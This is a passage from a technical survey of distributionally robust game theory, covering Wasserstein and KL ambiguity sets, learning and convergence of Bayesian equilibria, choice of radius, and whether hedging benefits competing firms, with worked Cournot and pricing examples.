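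Wasserstein games are also harder to solve when players use different observations and radii. The usual reformulation writes each player's worst cases as constraints, which contain the rivals' actions because the payoffs do. Wang and colleagues note that sharing these private constraints would make the problem easier but would also change the game by introducing cooperation.

They avoid this by giving each player a fixed penalty λ_i in place of a ball. With squared distance, player i minimizes the average over its own observations ξ_k of

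max_ξ [ cost_i(x, ξ) − λ_i·‖ξ − ξ_k‖² ].

A smaller λ_i makes the player more cautious. In the two-firm game, the worst demand for a firm producing q is q/(2λ) below each observation. When λ is 5/6 and a firm produces 2.5, it subtracts 1.5 from every observed demand. Both firms therefore produce 2.5 in equilibrium, as they do with a ball of radius 1.5. Wang and colleagues point out that the right penalty always reproduces the equilibrium of the corresponding ball. But that penalty generally depends on the equilibrium, as it does here, so a player who wants a particular radius cannot determine the penalty in advance.

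In each round of the algorithm, every player draws one observation, finds an outcome that is nearly the worst for that player, and takes a small step that would reduce its cost at that outcome. After T rounds, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium, averaged over the rounds, is of order 1/√T plus the error allowed in finding the worst outcomes. If that error is negligible, halving the typical distance takes about 16 times as many rounds. Each round takes little computation, however, because it uses only one observation per player.

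The method relies on the penalized game being strongly monotone. Wang and colleagues show that this holds if costs are concave in ξ and

μ > √n · max_i [ L_xi·L_ξi/(2λ_i) ],

where n is the number of players and μ describes the game without penalties. L_xi limits how much ξ can change player i's marginal cost, and L_ξi limits how much the players' actions can change the effect of ξ on its cost. Both equal 1 in the two-firm game, so λ must be above 0.71. This covers a λ of 5/6 but not firms so cautious that they produce less than 2.43 each. The bound is pessimistic here, because a λ of 5/6 actually raises μ from 1 to 1.6.

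### All the equilibria of a finite game

Best responses and gradient steps find at most one equilibrium at a time. For games with finitely many actions, Loizou instead describes the whole set of equilibria as the solutions of a system of equations and inequalities. When the rivals' strategies are fixed, duality turns each player's problem into a linear program. The system combines the optimality conditions for every player's program, and its solutions include the dual variables as well as the strategies.

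The system is multilinear because it multiplies together the probabilities that different players give to their actions. It also grows quickly. Five players with four actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions, and each combination can have an uncertain payoff for every player. The approach is therefore most useful in small games where the number of equilibria matters.

One of the equilibria reported in Loizou's inspection example was not an equilibrium, so the output is worth checking. An analyst can hold the rivals' strategies fixed and calculate how much each player could gain by changing its own. This takes one robust optimization per player, far less work than finding the equilibrium, and it works for any solution method.

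### What robustness adds to the cost of a BANE

Computing a BANE requires only averages, which a computer can estimate by drawing a parameter from a player's posterior and then an outcome from the corresponding distribution. Liu and colleagues note that each such pair gives an unbiased estimate of the player's objective, so standard stochastic optimization methods apply.

Computing a BDRNE requires several sampled outcomes for each parameter. A KL ball around a single sampled outcome contains only that outcome, so with one outcome per parameter, the sampled problem is the same as for a BANE, whatever the radius. Using only a few outcomes causes a milder version of this error. On average, sampling makes the worst case look better than it is. For example, if high demand has a probability of 0.7, there is a 17 per cent chance that five sampled outcomes are all high, and the ball around that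 sample excludes low demand.

With 100 parameters and 100 outcomes for each, a computer must evaluate 10,000 payoffs to test each action. A player that sets a single price must choose 101 numbers, the price and 100 values of λ. Liu and colleagues warn that such problems can become large and suggest putting the ambiguity set around the distribution of the parameters instead. A KL ball there would need only one λ, but it would guard against wrong weights on the candidates rather than wrong candidates.

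| Player's problem | Extra unknowns | Sampling or search needed |
|---|---|---|
| BANE | None | One outcome per parameter |
| KL ball around the predictive distribution | One λ | One outcome per parameter |
| BDRNE | One λ per parameter | Many outcomes per parameter |
| Wasserstein ball around the data | One λ | A worst outcome for every observation |
| Wasserstein penalty | None | A worst outcome for one observation per step |

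Fixing a KL penalty instead of a radius can remove nearly all the extra computation. With a fixed penalty, the player minimizes the entropic risk measure, which is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary average E[exp(γ·loss)]. If the player applies the measure to the predictive distribution, the computation therefore needs no λ and no nested sampling.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on two phone makers that each set one price. They chose priors that give a formula for the posterior, which avoids slower ways of sampling from it. They don't report running times or how many parameters or outcomes they drew, so the test doesn't show how much extra computation robustness requires.

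The computed prices may also be inaccurate. With five observations, firm 1's price, in thousands of dollars, was 9.30 at a radius of 0.01, 8.93 at 0.1 and 8.36 at 0.5. The price should approach the BANE price as the radius shrinks to zero, so the BANE price should probably be above 9.30, but it is reported as 9.10. The same pattern appears with 20 and 50 observations. Sampling or solver error could plausibly explain the discrepancy, but that error would be about as large as the reported difference between the BANE price and the price at a radius of 0.1.

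The test also does not meet the method's conditions. When customers are very sensitive to price, a firm's profit stops being concave once its price exceeds its cost by slightly more than 2/α, where α is their sensitivity. The test uses a gamma distribution for α, which has no upper limit, so at any price above cost, profit is not concave for some possible values of α. The average profit may still have a single peak, but the general theorem does not guarantee it.

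Private types add more computation because each player has to find an action for every type. In Tao and Xu's test, two firms each have 31 possible costs, so there are 62 prices to find. If each firm's type had two components with 31 values each, there would be 1,922. A firm that evaluates each candidate distribution separately also has to consider every combination of its own type, its rival's type and the parameter. With 31 values for each, that is 29,791 combinations, compared with 961 if the firm first averages the candidates into a predictive distribution.

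Tao and Xu also show that a firm using the predictive distribution can minimize its average risk over all its types and obtain the same strategy as if it solved a separate problem for each type. For common risk measures such as CVaR and the entropic risk measure, a computer can then draw both firms' types together, instead of drawing a new sample of the rival's types for each of the firm's own.

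## Whether more data removes the need to hedge

A firm with only five years of sales figures has good reason to doubt its estimate of demand, but it ought to become less cautious as it collects more data. Whether its caution should disappear completely depends on the kind of error it fears. Bayes' rule will eventually pick out the best-fitting member of a family of distributions, even if every distribution in that family is wrong.

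### Learning the distribution of types

Tao and Xu study the favourable case, in which the family contains the true distribution. The same players meet in many rounds. In each round, they receive new types drawn from a joint distribution whose parameter θ* nobody knows. Each player learns its own type and chooses the action that is best for that round alone. Afterward, everyone sees all the types and updates their beliefs about θ*. The players may start with different priors.

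A player in this model doesn't know its rivals' current types, and it doesn't know the distribution that generates them. Tao and Xu define one equilibrium that treats these two risks separately and another that merges them. In the separate version, for every player j and every type t_j,

x_j = s_j(t_j) minimizes R_θ[ r_{t_−j | t_j, θ}[ loss_j(x_j, s_−j(t_−j), t_j, t_−j) ] ].

Both r and R are risk measures, such as an average or CVaR. The inner measure r measures risk over the rivals' types, with θ fixed. The outer measure R then combines the results across values of θ, using the player's posterior. A player can therefore be more averse to uncertainty about the distribution than to uncertainty about its rivals' types.

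In the merged version, the player first averages the candidate joint distributions into one predictive distribution. It then conditions this distribution on its own type and applies a single risk measure:

x_j = s_j(t_j) minimizes r_{t_−j | t_j}[ loss_j(x_j, s_−j(t_−j), t_j, t_−j) ].

The two versions differ even when every risk measure is a plain average. Let π(θ) be the player's posterior weight on θ, and let p_j(t_j|θ) be the probability of its own type under θ. The separate version weights each candidate by π(θ), while the merged version weights it by

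π(θ) · p_j(t_j|θ) / Σ_θ′ π(θ′) · p_j(t_j|θ′).

This is Bayes' rule with one more observation, the player's own type.

Suppose that each of the two firms privately knows whether its unit cost is 0 or 3, and that mean demand is 9. Each firm independently has low costs with probability 1/4 under one candidate distribution and 3/4 under the other, and the candidates have equal weight. In the separate version, a firm assigns probability 0.5 to its rival having low costs, whatever its own costs are. It produces 3.25 if its costs are low and 1.75 if they are high. In the merged version, a low-cost firm assigns probability 0.625 to its rival also having low costs. Since a low-cost rival would produce more, the firm cuts its output to 3.17. A high-cost firm thinks its rival is less likely to have low costs, so it raises its output to 1.83.

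This difference arises because the separate version leaves out a piece of evidence, not because of attitudes to risk. If that evidence were included, players who care only about averages would choose the same actions in both versions.

### How fast the strategies converge

Tao and Xu prove that both equilibria approach the equilibrium the players would reach if they knew θ*. In the standard case, after N rounds, no player's strategy is off by more than a constant divided by √N at any type. This holds with any chosen probability below one, once N is large enough. If both equilibria use the same risk measure for the rivals' types, the gap between them shrinks at least as fast.

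The theorem requires each player's loss to be strongly convex in its own action, the contraction condition to hold, and the distribution of the rivals' types to vary smoothly with θ near θ*. Tao and Xu also assume that the posterior's expected squared error falls at a known rate, which they take from earlier work on Bayesian learning. They therefore assume that beliefs become accurate and prove that strategies then do too.

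In the proof, a small error in beliefs slightly changes a player's marginal risk, and so the player's best response. The contraction condition limits how much the players' reactions to one another can multiply this first change. In the price game that Tao and Xu test, the multiplier is at most 1.5 for firms that care only about averages and about 6 with the caution they assume. Caution therefore weakens the guarantee but does not change the rate.

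More data removes only the players' caution about the distribution. Players who dislike uncertainty about their rivals' types still dislike it when they know θ*, and the limiting equilibrium reflects this. The theorem also applies only if there is a limit on how much extra weight the outer measure can give a candidate relative to its posterior weight. This excludes players who prepare for the worst candidate that has any weight, since they might stay cautious about the distribution however strong the evidence became.

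Tao and Xu ran 200 simulations in which two firms had private costs between 0.5 and 1.5 and set prices between 1 and 3. The true mean cost was 1, but one firm's prior centred on 0.65 and the other's on 1.35. The median of the largest error in any price fell from about 0.02 after one round to about 0.0008 after 500. The gap between the two equilibria fell from about 0.02 to 0.00008, faster than the theorem guarantees. A likely reason is that a player's own type shifts its beliefs roughly in proportion to the posterior variance, which falls like 1/N. Tao and Xu found the same pattern when they replaced linear demand with a model of two customer groups that differ in price sensitivity.

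However, prices were nearly right from the start. After one round, the less accurate firm's beliefs about the mean cost were typically off by about 0.26, but prices of around 2.6 were off by less than 1 per cent. A firm uses the mean cost only to forecast its rival's price, and it can base much of that forecast on its own cost, because the two costs are correlated. The test confirms the theory, but in a game where not knowing the distribution did little harm.

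The players also have unusually good information, because they see every rival's cost after each round and costs in different rounds are independent. Tao and Xu point out that public disclosures can reveal past costs, but many firms keep theirs secret. A firm with low costs this year will probably have low costs next year too, so its rivals would learn less from each new round than they do in the model.

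### When no candidate is right

If the family does not contain the true distribution P*, the posterior favours the candidates closest to it in KL divergence. To see why, compare two candidates, a and b. Each observation ξ adds ln( p_a(ξ)/p_b(ξ) ) to the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior weights. The average of this term under the true distribution is

KL(P*‖Q_b) − KL(P*‖Q_a).

If a is closer to the truth, the average is positive, and a's weight relative to b's grows roughly exponentially.

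Suppose the true chance of high demand is 0.6 and the two firms consider only 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence from the true distribution is 0.192 for 0.3 and 0.023 for 0.7. If 30 of the first 50 years have high demand and the prior weights are equal, the posterior weight on 0.7 is about 4,800 times the weight on 0.3. Firms that average over the posterior then plan on a mean of 10.2 and produce 3.4 each, although they would produce 3.2 if they knew the true distribution. Another thousand years of data would not correct this error, because it would shift even more weight to 0.7.

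Many candidates can also be equally close. In an example from Liu and colleagues, ξ is uniform between 0 and 1. The family consists of tent-shaped densities, which equal 1/2 except within a distance of 1/4 from a peak at θ, where they rise in a straight line to 5/2. The peak can lie anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. For every such θ, the divergence is

1/2 + ln 2 − (5/8) · ln 5,

or about 0.187. Sliding the tent along does not change how well it fits a flat distribution.

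These candidates fit equally well but lead to different decisions. The mean of ξ under a candidate is 1/4 + θ/2, which ranges from 0.375 to 0.625, while the true mean is 0.5. If demand is 6 + 6ξ, firms that settle on a peak at θ = 1/4 expect demand of 8.25 and produce 2.75 each, while firms that settle on θ = 3/4 expect 9.75 and produce 3.25 each.

When several candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the true chance of high demand is 0.5 and the candidates are 0.3 and 0.7. Each high year multiplies the relative weight of 0.7 by 7/3, and each low year divides it by 7/3. The weights depend on the number of high years minus the number of low years, which can grow without limit in either direction. A firm that starts with equal weights has a 76 per cent chance of giving one candidate a weight of at least 0.967 after 100 years, although both are equally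 wrong. If the record continues, the favoured candidate will eventually change. In the tent example, too, chance clusters in the data determine which peak gets the most weight in the posterior.

The convergence theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that the posterior approaches a fixed distribution over the closest candidates. When there is only one closest candidate, they can rely on a result from Shapiro and colleagues. When there are several, the assumption can fail, as it does with 0.3 and 0.7, and firms with separate records can then keep disagreeing. In the tent example, if firm 1 favours a peak at 1/4 and firm 2 favours one at 3/4, firm 1 produces 2.25 and firm 2 produces 3.75.

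### Sensitivity to the posterior and to the model

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure how much each kind of error could cost a single decision-maker. They put one ball around the posterior weights and another around each candidate distribution, then consider the worst case over both. With small KL balls of radius η around the posterior and ε around the candidates, the worst expected payoff is about

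average payoff − √(2η) · SD_θ[μ_θ] − √(2ε) · E_θ[σ_θ],

where μ_θ and σ_θ are the mean and standard deviation of the payoff under candidate θ. The first deduction depends on how much the candidates' expected payoffs differ, which Gotoh and colleagues call posterior sensitivity. The second depends on how variable the payoff is when θ is known, which they call likelihood sensitivity.

Learning removes the first deduction, for doubt about which candidate is best, but usually not the second, for error in the candidates themselves. In the two-firm game with candidates of 0.3 and 0.7, mean demand is 7.8 under the first candidate and 10.2 under the second. With equal weights, the standard deviation of these means is 1.2. After five high years, the weight on 0.7 is 0.986 and the standard deviation of the means falls to 0.28. The standard deviation of demand under either candidate stays at 2.75. A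 firm's profits vary in proportion to these standard deviations, so a small error in the best candidate would hurt the firm as much after it has identified that candidate as before.

Posterior sensitivity can also be zero before the firm learns anything. If one candidate distribution puts equal probability on demand of 6 and 12, and another puts equal probability on 8 and 10, mean demand is 9 under both, so a firm whose profit is linear in demand does not need to know which is right.

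Neither measure shows whether the model is wrong. If the true chance is 0.5 but a firm has become nearly certain that it is 0.7, the firm's posterior sensitivity is almost zero, because it gives the other candidate almost no weight. Likelihood sensitivity measures how much damage an error of a given size would do, not how large the error is, so it would be the same for a firm that had tested its model on a thousand years of data as for one that had chosen the same model without any data. The result of Gotoh and colleagues therefore shows that if well-informed players stay cautious, the reason must be doubt about the model rather than its parameters. It does not prove that they should stay cautious.

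### Why a fixed radius never stops mattering

Liu and colleagues prove that if a sequence of BDRNEs approaches a limit as the data accumulate, the limit is also a BDRNE, with the limiting posterior and the same radius. Their stated rate of convergence relies on the growth condition that contradicts their other assumptions, but the result about the limit does not depend on that condition.

If the family contains the true distribution, the posterior converges to it, but the players still prepare for the worst case in a ball around it. Suppose the true chance of high demand is 0.7 and the radius is 0.1. The firms eventually become certain of 0.7, yet they still plan on a chance of 0.485. Each produces 2.97 however much data they collect, while firms that average over the posterior approach the true equilibrium output of 3.4. A fixed radius is harmless only in special cases, such as when the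 risk adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever the player does.

If the family is wrong, the ball may move the players closer to the true equilibrium or further from it. In this game, it offsets the error when the model is too optimistic and adds to it when the model is too pessimistic. Suppose the radius is 0.023. If the true chance is 0.6, the posterior settles on 0.7 and the lowest chance in the ball is almost exactly 0.6, so the firms produce the correct 3.2 each. If the true chance is 0.4, the posterior settles on 0.3 and the firms prepare for a chance of 0.206. They produce 2.41 each, compared with 2.6 without a ball and 2.8 in the true equilibrium.

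Players who are sure that their family of distributions contains the true one can let the radius shrink to zero, because the posterior already accounts for their uncertainty about the parameter. But if the family is wrong, more data does not bring its closest member any nearer to the true distribution. When the true chance is 0.6, a radius below 0.023 excludes the true distribution, no matter how much data the players have.

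### Letting the radius shrink with the sample

A player can avoid assuming a family of distributions by centring the ball on the frequencies in its record. As the record grows, these frequencies approach the true distribution, so the ball's radius can shrink. If it shrinks too fast, the ball will often exclude the true distribution, and if too slowly, the players stay more cautious than they need to be.

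For a risk with two possible outcomes, a ball of KL radius 1.92/N contains the true distribution with a probability of about 95 per cent when N is large, because 2N times the divergence approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. By the earlier approximation for small balls, the planning mean is then about 1.96·σ/√N below the observed mean, where σ is the standard deviation of demand. The planning mean is therefore the lower end of an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, so a robust firm in this game plans on a cautious estimate of the mean.

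A Wasserstein ball can give a guarantee that holds for every sample size N. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the observed share of outcomes below a level differs from the true share by at most 1.36/√N at every level simultaneously. For a single quantity such as demand, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves that plot the two shares. If demand always lies between 6 and 12, this area is at most 6 × 1.36/√N, or about 8.15/√N. The ball with this radius therefore contains the true distribution at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever its shape between those limits.

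The table gives the radii and outputs for two firms that share a record in which half the years were high.

| Years of data | KL radius | Output of each firm | Wasserstein radius | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.096 | 2.57 | 1.82 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 2.80 | 0.81 | 2.73 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2.90 | 0.41 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2.98 | 0.08 | 2.97 |

Both sets of outputs approach 3 slowly, because halving the remaining difference takes about four times as much data. A firm that gets one observation a year will never have enough data to ignore the ambiguity, but a shop that records its sales every day might.

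The Wasserstein radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks much more slowly when ξ has many components. In general, for d > 2 components, it falls only at the rate N^(−1/d). With ten components, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

### Guarantees for payoffs and for equilibria

If a player's ball contains the true distribution, its true expected payoff from any action is at least the worst-case expected payoff from that action. This bound holds for all actions at once, so it holds for an equilibrium action that the player chose after seeing the data. With 100 years of data and the Wasserstein radius in the table, each firm's worst-case expected profit is 7.44. If high and low demand are equally likely, its true expected profit is 9.67.

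Pantazis, Franci and Grammatico (2023), in *On Data-Driven Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Problems with Heterogeneous Uncertainty*, prove finite-sample guarantees for games in which players have different data and face different risks. Such guarantees have to combine the players' confidence levels. If two firms each use a ball that has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true distribution of its risk, the chance that both balls do so is at least 90 per cent.

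The payoff guarantee covers errors about demand but not errors about the rival. If firm 2 produces one unit more than firm 1 expected, firm 1's expected profit falls by 2.73, possibly to below the guaranteed level.

If the true distribution lies in the Wasserstein ball, the equilibrium also limits how much a player can gain by changing its action while its rivals keep to theirs. Suppose that a one-unit change in ξ changes a player's payoff by at most K, whatever the player does. If the ball has radius ε, every distribution in it is within 2ε of the true one, so an action's true expected payoff is at most 2Kε above its worst-case expectation. The equilibrium action maximizes the worst-case expectation, and its true expected payoff is at least that high. The player therefore cannot gain more than 2Kε by switching to another action. With 100 years of data and a capacity of 4 units per firm,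 this bound is 6.5, but the most that either firm could actually gain is 0.17.

Neither guarantee ensures that the players' actions are close to those in the equilibrium under the true distribution. If each player's payoff varies little with its own action, the players can be far from that equilibrium and still have little to gain by deviating. Pantazis, Franci and Grammatico prove that the set of robust equilibria approaches the set of true equilibria as data accumulate, but bounding the distance for a given sample requires further conditions, such as strong monotonicity or contraction. The two-firm game satisfies both. If the firms share a record and the ball contains the true distribution, the mean they plan on is at most twice the radius below the true mean. Each firm's output is therefore at most two thirds of the radius below its true equilibrium output, or 0.54 with 100 years of data.

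Tao and Xu's theorem reaches a stronger conclusion because it covers the strategies themselves, but it holds only if the true distribution belongs to the family. The Wasserstein guarantees do not assume a family, but they require enough data to estimate the whole distribution.

### Choosing the radius in practice

Radii that guarantee coverage are usually larger than a player needs, because they protect against every error in the distribution, including errors that do not affect the decision. In the two-firm game, only errors in the mean affect the decision.

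Cross-validation is a common way to choose the radius. The player uses part of its record to calculate its best action at several radii, then compares how these actions would have performed on the rest. The chosen radius depends on how the player scores performance. If a firm's rival keeps its output fixed, the firm's average profit falls with the square of the error in its own output. The sample mean is right on average, so planning on a lower mean increases the average squared error. A firm that scores radii by average profit should therefore choose zero, apart from chance variation in the data. It has a reason to choose a positive radius only if it also cares about bad years or the variability of its profits.

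In a game, the player must also decide what to assume about its rivals, and past data on demand cannot settle this. The rivals may change their actions when the player changes its radius, so a radius that performs best against fixed rivals may not perform best in equilibrium.

Gotoh and colleagues suggest treating the choice as a trade-off between expected performance and sensitivity. They prove that for small balls, the robust decisions come close to the best available combinations of the two. Suppose the rival produces 3 and demand is equally likely to be 6 or 12. If a firm lowers its output from 3 to 2.9, its expected profit falls by about 0.1 per cent and the standard deviation of its profit falls by 3.3 per cent. If it lowers output to 2.5, expected profit falls by 2.8 per cent and the standard deviation by 16.7 per cent. Each further cut in output lowers expected profit by more for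 the same reduction in risk.

### When the distribution changes

All these results assume that past and future observations come from the same distribution. If demand drifts, a longer record reduces sampling error but includes less relevant years. Suppose mean demand may change by up to 0.05 a year, and the standard deviation of demand is 3. Drift may put an average of the last N years off by about 0.025·N, and a 95 per cent allowance for sampling error adds 5.88/√N. The total is smallest, at about 1.8, when the firm uses about 24 years of data. Two firms that observe an average demand of 9 and subtract this allowance plan for demand of 7.2 and produce 2.4 each, however long their records are.

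## Whether hedging leaves players better off

For a single decision-maker, hedging lowers profit if the best guess is right and raises it if conditions are as bad as feared. In a game, rivals can respond to the hedge, and their responses can reduce a player's profit by more than the hedge saves. But if everyone hedges, all players may gain.

### One cautious firm or two

Suppose firm 2 always produces 3, and firm 1 hedges by planning on a mean demand of 7.5 instead of 9. Firm 1 cuts its output from 3 to 2.25. Its average profit falls from 9 to 8.44 if the true mean is 9, but rises from 4.50 to 5.06 if the true mean is 7.5.

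However, if firm 2 anticipates this caution, it produces more. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 2 and firm 2 produces 3.5. Firm 1 then earns 7 if the true mean is 9 and 4 if it is 7.5, so hedging lowers its profit even in the case it prepared for. Firm 1 is still guaranteed an average profit of at least 4 under every distribution in its ambiguity set, but without hedging it would have been guaranteed at least 4.50.

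| Behaviour | Firm 1's profit if the mean is 9 | Firm 1's profit if the mean is 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm hedges | 9 | 4.50 |
| Only firm 1 hedges, and firm 2 still produces 3 | 8.44 | 5.06 |
| Only firm 1 hedges, and firm 2 adjusts | 7 | 4 |
| Both firms hedge | 10 | 6.25 |

When both firms hedge, each produces 2.5 and earns more than it would if neither did, whichever mean is true. At outputs of 3, each firm is already producing its best output, so a small change barely affects its own profit. The rival's output matters much more, because each unit the rival cuts raises the price by 1 on everything the firm sells. If both firms cut back, each gains more from its rival's cut than it loses from its own. But if only one cuts back, its rival expands and the cautious firm loses.

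The shared gain does not give either firm a reason to hedge. Suppose the true mean is 9 and each firm announces in advance whether it will hedge. A firm earns 7 by hedging and 9 by not hedging if its rival does not hedge, and 10 or 12.25 respectively if its rival does. Each firm would therefore choose not to hedge, although both would earn more if both hedged, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm could also profit from a reputation for overconfidence. If firm 2 knew that firm 1 was planning on a mean of 11.25, firm 1 would produce 4.5, firm 2 would produce 2.25, and firm 1 would earn 10.125.

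The gain from joint caution also has a limit. With a true mean of 9, two firms that plan on 6.75 produce 2.25 each and earn 10.125 each, as they would in a cartel. If they plan on 6, they produce less than a cartel would, and each earns 10. Hedging can also reduce both firms' profits if demand is much stronger than they expect. Two firms that plan on 7.5 earn less than two that plan on 9 if the true mean is above 11.

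The firms gain at their customers' expense. When the true mean is 9 but both firms plan on 7.5, the average price rises from 3 to 4. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they pay, falls by 5.5, from 18 to 12.5, while the firms together gain only 2.

When firms have different costs, hedging may not benefit all of them. *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2009) points out that when two Cournot firms have different unit costs, their combined profit is highest if only the lower-cost firm produces. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is zero and firm 2's is 3.5. If neither hedges, firm 2 produces 0.67 and earns 0.44. If both plan on 7.5, firm 2's output falls to 0.17, a much larger percentage drop than firm 1's. Firm 2's profit falls to 0.28, while firm 1's rises from 17.4 to 18.9.

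### Measuring the price of robustness

*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* calls the amount that a cautious player could gain by changing only its own action the opportunity cost of uncertainty. When both firms produce 2.5 and the true mean is 9, a firm that stopped hedging alone could produce 3.25 and earn 10.56 instead of 10, so its opportunity cost is 0.56. But if both firms stopped hedging, each would earn 9 instead of 10. A positive opportunity cost therefore does not show that caution has made the firms worse off.

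The comparison becomes harder when caution creates new equilibria. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* describes a Cournot duopoly that has only one equilibrium without uncertainty, and it is symmetric. When the firms prepare for the worst outcome, the duopoly can have several equilibria, some of them asymmetric. This can happen because a cautious firm does not always produce less when its rival produces more.

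A small change to the two-firm game has a similar effect. Suppose each firm sells its own version of the product and does not know which of two formulas gives its price:

9 − own output − rival's output, or

9 − 1.5 × own output − 0.5 × rival's output.

Each firm would produce 3 if both knew that the first formula was right, and 2.57 if both knew that the second was. If each prepares for the worse formula, any equal pair of outputs between 2.57 and 3 is an equilibrium. A firm that produces more than its rival does worse under the second formula, and one that produces less does worse under the first, so each has a reason to match the other. Each firm's profit is 9.92 at the lowest of these outputs and 9 at the highest, so their profits depend on which equilibrium they reach.

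Caution can lead firms to produce more when they are guarding against missed sales. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk find that firms that minimize their largest possible loss relative to the best action raise their output at an increasing rate as uncertainty about the demand curve grows. In the two-firm game, allowing for demand of 18 raised each firm's output from 3 to 4. The extra output benefits customers, but if the true mean is 9, it lowers each firm's profit from 9 to 4.

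### The mobile-phone test

Liu and colleagues compared several rules in a simulated market with two mobile-phone makers. Firm 1's phone performs better but costs $6,000 to make, compared with $5,000 for firm 2's. Each customer buys one of the phones or neither, depending on performance, price and chance. Customers differ in how much they value performance and how much they mind the price. The firms know that both traits follow gamma distributions, but each firm has to estimate one parameter of each distribution from a sample.

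The table gives firm 1's equilibrium price in thousands of dollars. The researchers also calculated a reference price of 9.53, using 200 observations to approximate the true distribution.

| Rule | 5 observations | 20 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies, no hedging | 10.19 | 9.63 | 9.64 |
| BANE | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.57 |
| BDRNE, radius 0.01 | 9.30 | 9.45 | 9.70 |
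| BDRNE, radius 0.1 | 8.93 | 9.09 | 9.34 |
| BDRNE, radius 0.5 | 8.36 | 8.55 | 8.80 |
| DRNE around the observed frequencies, radius 0.1 | 8.95 | 8.64 | 8.66 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that BDRNE has an advantage over DRNE because, at a radius of 0.1, its price is closer to the reference price. The BDRNE price is closer with 20 or 50 observations, but with five the DRNE price is slightly closer. Equal radii also do not imply equal caution, because the balls in the BDRNE surround smooth gamma distributions, while the ball in the DRNE can only change the weights on customers already in the sample.

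The test gives little reason to prefer hedging to averaging. With 50 observations, the BANE price is closest to the reference. With 5 or 20, the BDRNE price at a radius of 0.01 is closest, but this is probably due to the sampling or solver error noted earlier rather than to hedging.

The design also favours averaging, because the true distribution belongs to the family of gamma distributions that the firms consider. The balls therefore protect the firms against an error they have not made. Measuring the value of hedging would also require cases where the true distribution lies outside the family. The ranking comes from only one experiment, so a different sample could change it. The existence theorem does not cover the test.

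A price close to the reference need not be more profitable, since profit also depends on the rival's price. The researchers report the profit that firm 1 expects under each rule's own assumptions, such as 0.61 for BANE and 0.42 for BDRNE at a radius of 0.1 with 50 observations. More pessimistic assumptions give a lower number, so these figures don't show whether hedging increased actual profits. To find out, the researchers would have to calculate the profits from both firms' chosen prices under the true distribution and compare them across rules.

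### Whom caution helps when firms set prices

Caution lowered prices in the phone test and output in the quantity game. In both cases, a firm acts as if demand were weaker than its best guess. But when both firms cut output, the market price rises, whereas lower prices help customers and usually hurt the firms.

Suppose each of two firms has no costs and sells, on average,

6 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price.

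In equilibrium, each firm charges 4 and earns 16. If both fear weaker demand and plan on 4.5 instead of 6, each charges 3. Each then earns 13.5 if demand is as strong as they first thought. If demand is as weak as they feared, each earns 9, but would have earned 10 if both had kept charging 4. Hedging together therefore leaves both firms worse off in either case, the opposite of the result in the quantity game.

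When neither firm hedges, each earns 16 if demand is strong and 10 if it is weak. A firm that hedges alone charges 3.20, and its rival responds by charging 3.80. The hedging firm then earns less if demand is strong (15.04) and slightly more if it is weak (10.24), while its rival earns less in both cases.

The phone makers also respond to each other in this way. When Liu and colleagues raised firm 1's production cost from $3,000 to $12,000, firm 1 raised its price and firm 2 raised its price by a smaller amount. A price cut by one firm should likewise lead the other to cut its price. The test does not show how much profit the firms would lose, but with 50 observations, firm 1's margin per phone is $3,570 at the BANE price and $2,660 at the DRNE price, about a quarter less.

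### Hedging against the rivals

The players so far have hedged against an outside risk, whereas those in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* hedge against one another's behaviour. A strategically robust equilibrium is a list of strategies s_1, …, s_n such that, for every player j,

s_j maximizes min_{R ∈ B_ε(s_−j)} E_R[u_j(s_j, x_−j)],

where B_ε(s_−j) contains every distribution R of the rivals' actions within a Wasserstein distance of ε from their equilibrium strategies. The players' fears therefore centre on what the rivals actually do in equilibrium, and change when that behaviour changes. In a DRNE, the ambiguity set does not depend on anyone's actions.

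When ε is zero, the robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. When ε is large enough, each player uses a security strategy, which prepares for anything its rivals could do. A KL ball would leave out every action that a rival does not use in equilibrium. With Wasserstein balls, a robust equilibrium exists under the same conditions as a Nash equilibrium in which players may randomize.

The paper's main example is a self-driving car approaching a parent and child who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits. In another, the car stops and the family crosses. In a third, both randomize. Each player fears that the other will switch to a different action with probability up to ε.

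Moderate caution protects both the car and the family with only a small downside, but under extreme caution neither moves. Once ε exceeds 0.03, the car slows down instead of maintaining its speed when it expects the family to wait. From 0.11 to 0.65, the only equilibrium is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. At 0.66 and above, the car stops but the family still waits. Slowing down gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining its speed if at least 3 per cent of pedestrians cross when they should wait.

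### Games in which caution improves coordination

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* also finds that hedging can raise every player's payoff even when nobody departs from the equilibrium, an effect it calls "coordination via robustification". In tests with four Cournot firms in three markets, all firms earned more than in the Nash equilibrium, whether or not they were identical. With two firms in one market, this hedging again works like a higher unit cost, and both firms gain because both cut output.

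In an inspection game, even a player who hedges alone can gain. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The payoffs are as follows, with the employee's first:

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the employee shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The employee earns 5 and the employer −2.5. If each fears that the other's probabilities may be off by 0.1, both frequencies fall to 0.4. The employee then earns 5.4 and the employer −1.4.

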